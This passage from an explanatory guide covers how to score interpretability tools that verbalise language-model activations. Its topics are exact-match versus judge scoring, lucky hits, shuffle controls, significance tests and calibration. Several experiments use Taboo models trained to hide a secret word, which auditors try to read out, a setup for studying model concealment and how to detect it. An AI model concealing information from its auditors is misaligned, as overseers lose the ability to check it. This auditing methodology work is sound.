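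Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment to address this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without changing which numbers it mentioned. Odd answers became much more common, and the model still always answered with a number. Random vectors had less effect.

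The vector evidently did more than promote one word. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but say that adding a vector for "penalized" may work much like adding that statement to the prompt. The experiment would then show that the model can use such information when someone inserts it, but not whether the original state was a belief about rewards. The behaviour is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered it, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

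A tester can detect an excessive push by comparing its size with the size of the edit. Suppose the two rebuilt activations each have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their difference then has length √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. With α = 0.5, the tester adds a vector 2.5 times as long as that difference. An effect that appears at α = 0.2 is more convincing than one that appears only at α = 0.5.

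Further questions can show whether the vector changed the concept or only the answer. After a swap from Texas to California, the target model should name Sacramento as the capital and Los Angeles as the largest city. The same vector should not change the model's answer about the capital of France. If the model answers "Sacramento" to that question too, the vector is just promoting that word.

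## Scoring free text and allowing for chance

Scoring a phrase takes more judgement than scoring a swap test, in which the model either answers "Sacramento" or doesn't. Suppose a prompt requires "photosynthesis" and its partner requires "fermentation". The scoring rule can determine whether a readout of the first prompt counts as correct.

| Readout | Exact match | Accepted synonyms | Lenient judge | Forced choice between the two names |
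|---|---|---|---|---|
| "photosynthetic reactions" | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| "leaves turning light into sugar" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "fermentation, not photosynthesis" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "a topic in biology" | Wrong | Wrong | Possibly right | Right half the time |

### Matching rules and their typical errors

Exact match takes no judgement, so every tester gets the same result. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses exact match on whole words, so "dancer" doesn't count as "dance". The paper warns that word matching misses paraphrases and counts incidental mentions.

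Missed paraphrases can lower a score a lot. Bersia and Gaintseva marked their oracles' answers twice, first by looking for the secret word and then with a judge model that also accepted close clues and associated words. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret scored 35% with the first method and 51% with the second, while those trained on a model with a different secret scored 71% and 86%. The gap between the two groups barely changed (36 points and 35), so the finding holds under both methods even though the scores differ.

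A list of accepted synonyms recovers some of these answers if the tester writes it before seeing any readouts. The typical error is making the list so broad that a stock phrase matches it. In tests on Taboo models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues also counted matches to a list of expressions about concealment, such as "secret" and "hint". In one training run, their autoencoder's descriptions came to match this list nearly 100% of the time at almost every position, regardless of the input. Every model in the test was hiding a word, so the descriptions were true, but they couldn't distinguish one model from another.

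A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but Bauer and colleagues found judges noisy on open-ended answers. Judges can also overlook correct content. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had an AI agent use an autoencoder's descriptions to work out how fine-tuning had changed models that give bad advice. The descriptions typically opened with a label for the text's format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent treated the labels as the main finding, which probably lowered the autoencoder's average grade. It scored 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for an Activation Oracle. A tester who uses a judge should mark a sample by hand and report how often the judge agrees with those marks.

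A forced choice avoids the problem of paraphrase but always produces an answer, even when the readout contains no relevant information. The outcome can also depend on habits such as favouring the option read last, which is why Donnelly and colleagues averaged over both orders. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" by default. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle had information that its default answer didn't reflect.

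### How vague descriptions earn credit

Bauer and colleagues call an answer vague if it is too generic to be proved false. "The model is considering how to respond" is almost never wrong, so it gets full marks on a score that counts only false statements. When they trained an oracle on better questions, its answers became more specific, and its measured rate of made-up details at first rose. They attribute the rise to the specific claims, which give a judge more to mark as false.

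*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites tests by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

A forced choice penalises vagueness only if the alternatives are close. Suppose there are 20 candidate concepts, and the description "a topic in biology" fits five of them, including the right one. A judge choosing from the full list has to guess among those five, so it is right 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. If the judge instead compares the right concept with one random alternative, 15 of the 19 alternatives are clearly wrong, and with the other four it has to guess between two concepts that both fit. The description then scores (15 + 2)/19, or 89%. With a close alternative such as "fermentation", it scores 50%.

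People also find meaning where there is none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found patterns in 80% of the sets for single coordinates of the model and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. The sentences for a random direction have something in common, so a convincing description of them isn't evidence that the model uses the direction.

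### Lucky hits in a top-ten list

Chance matters even when the scoring rule is strict. A template lens ranks about 12,700 words, and a tester typically counts a hit if the right one is in the top ten. If every word were equally likely to appear there, one readout would include a given word by luck with probability 10/12,700, or about 0.08%. For m independent readouts, the probability of at least one lucky hit is

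P(lucky hit) = 1 − (1 − 10/12,700)^m

The table applies this to a test with 126 prompts, the number that Gurnee and colleagues used to compare hidden concepts of different lengths.

| Readouts searched per prompt | Probability of a lucky hit | Expected lucky hits in 126 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer at 1 position | 0.08% | 0.1 |
| 50 layers at 1 position | 3.9% | 5 |
| 50 layers at 20 positions | 54.5% | 69 |

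The second row resembles the main benchmark in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Five hits by chance would not make a bad lens look accurate. But if a tester searched every position of a 20-token prompt, a lens that returned random words would appear to recover more than half of the hidden concepts.

Both assumptions behind these figures are simplifications. Neighbouring layers usually give similar lists, so there are fewer independent chances of a match. If 50 layers produced only ten distinct lists, the 3.9% would fall to 0.8%. Words also differ in how often they appear. A word that appears in 5% of all lists would have a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent lists. Testers tend to choose well-known concepts, which are probably more common in readouts than the average entry.

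The simplest correction is to choose the layer and position on practice items and then score only that readout. This reduces the expected number of lucky hits from 69 to 0.1, but it will miss concepts that appear at other layers or positions.

A tester who has to search many places can measure the chance rate directly with the shuffle control. The tester looks for each prompt's concept in the readouts of another prompt, searching the same number of layers and positions. The other prompt has to be on a different subject, because a related one might really involve the concept. The measured rate already allows for similar layers and common words. Suppose 60 of 126 concepts appear in the right readouts and 14 in the wrong ones. The score, corrected in the same way as Denamganaï's, is (60 − 14)/(126 − 14), or 41%, instead of 48%.

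Such a control can change what a result means. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one concept was in the J-lens top ten, the other was there too 46% of the time. The rate was 53% when they measured the second concept on a separate prompt, so the 46% is not evidence that the model combines the two. For a concept and a mental calculation, the figures were 9% and 29%, so the calculation seemed to crowd out the concept.

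### Significance tests and margins of error

Searching many places for a signal can produce false positives by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which tested many brain regions without correcting for their number, found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake on a language model with random weights. Several combinations of layer and direction were correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% significance level, even though the network had learned nothing. With 1,000 independent tests, about 50 would pass that level by chance.

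To find out how unusual a lens's score is, the tester can shuffle the answers among the prompts B times and count the number of shuffles, r, that score at least as high as the real pairing:

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold. Shuffling reuses the saved readouts, so it takes almost no extra computing time. Each shuffle must repeat every step of the original search. For example, if the tester picked the best layer for the real pairing, they must also pick the best layer for each shuffle.

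Ruling out luck still leaves the size of the score uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues use 95% Wilson intervals, which for a score p on n items run between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Their swap test had 59 pairs of concepts with multi-token names. With that many pairs, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 62%, so a lens that scored 45% and one that scored 55% could be equally good. If both lenses were tested on the same pairs, the tester can learn more from the pairs where only one lens succeeded. Suppose one lens alone succeeded on nine pairs and the other alone on three. Equally good lenses would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

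### "Book" in 40% of descriptions

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the shuffled comparison to check descriptions of activation differences. They took autoencoders trained on four original models and applied them to 20 Taboo models per original. On neutral prompts, they subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and used the autoencoder to generate four descriptions of the difference. They counted a hit if at least one of the four contained the secret word.

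Most of the Taboo words appeared much more often in readouts for the model trained on them than in readouts for the other models. "Book" was the main exception. With Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared in 40% of the readouts for models trained on other words, which explains why the model trained on "book" had seemed so easy to read. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser extent.

Allowing four attempts increases such errors. If the four descriptions were independent and each had a 12% chance of containing "book", at least one would contain it about 40% of the time (1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40). A results table should therefore also give the hit rate for a single description.

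The number of prompts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The secret was often easiest to read at tokens before the user's message, where the activation is the same whatever the user writes. At those positions, using 20 prompts just repeats the same measurement 20 times.

The same control can also support a result. After further training on six of the Taboo models, the Qwen autoencoder named the secret of seven new ones in 35.8% of cases, up from 9.2%. The rate for wrong words stayed mostly below 2%, which suggests that the autoencoder had not simply learned to mention more concrete nouns. The main exception was "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6% of the readouts for some of the other models.

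### How confident is an oracle in one answer?

A user can't tell from an average score whether to believe a particular answer. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of assigning a confidence to an Activation Oracle's answer. They used four oracles based on Qwen and Gemma models and the secret-word task with 20 words. They tested each method on 6,000 samples per oracle, combining each word with 100 prompts for the Taboo model and three questions for the oracle.

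Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. A method could get a low error by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, so the table also shows the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ranges cover the four oracles.

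| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53% to 65% | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22% to 43% | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22% to 43% | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22% to 43% | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
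| A number that the oracle writes | 22% to 43% | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.53 |

Scoring the 20 listed candidates was the most accurate method, and its confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. When the oracle answered freely, nearly all its errors were outside the list, such as "secret", "password" or an empty reply. On those same samples, scoring the candidates found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The oracle therefore had information about the right word that its written answer left out in favor of generic words. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list. The 20 words are also mostly unrelated, and close alternatives would be harder to separate.

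For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling 20 answers and using the share of the most common one as the confidence. In two examples from a model hiding the word "blue", this gave 75% to a correct answer and 10% to a wrong one, while the oracle wrote a confidence of 100% both times. The amount of randomness in the sampling affects calibration, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose that amount. Ten samples gave most of the benefit.

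Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Like recurrence across tokens, agreement between samples can't be used to detect a stereotype that the oracle repeats every time.

Asking the oracle how confident it was did not give a useful score. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle reported higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. Reading the probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", did give a useful signal from the same question.

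The 6,000 samples are not independent, because every word has its own Taboo model and some words are much easier than others. With the Qwen3-8B oracle, the agreement method was right 83% of the time on "moon" and 12% on "rock". If all the samples for a word succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent tests, and a score of 50% would have an interval of about 30% to 70%. Torrielli and colleagues therefore resampled whole words, and the comparisons between methods came out the same in almost every resample.

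Two of these methods are harder to use when the answers are phrases. To count agreement, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether "black hole" and "collapsed star" are the same answer. Scoring candidates by their probability tends to favour short or common names. One remedy is to subtract the score each candidate gets with an unrelated activation, so that only the increase due to the right activation counts.

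### What a results table should contain

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their null comparisons, their uncertainty and the scope of their claim. For a multi-token lens, this means reporting more than a hit rate. The example column is for the imaginary lens that found 60 of 126 concepts.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and scope | Unspoken intermediates in one-sentence riddles, one model |
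| Independent items | 126 prompts, each with a different concept |
| Items and words removed | 24 prompts that the model answered wrongly; 15 words that appear in most readouts |
| Places searched | 50 layers at one position, chosen on practice items |
| Matching rule | Whole phrase or a synonym listed beforehand |
| Attempts per item | One list of ten phrases |
| Hits | 60 of 126 (48%, interval 39% to 56%) |
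| Hits with another prompt's answers | 14 of 126 (11%) |
| Hits by a reader with only the text | 38 of 126 (30%) |
| Hits by length of name | Separate scores for one, two, three and four tokens |

If a judge did the scoring, the table also needs the judge model, its instructions and its agreement with human markers. If the lens gives a confidence score, the table needs the calibration error and the AUC. Publishing the raw readouts lets other researchers apply a stricter rule without rerunning the model.
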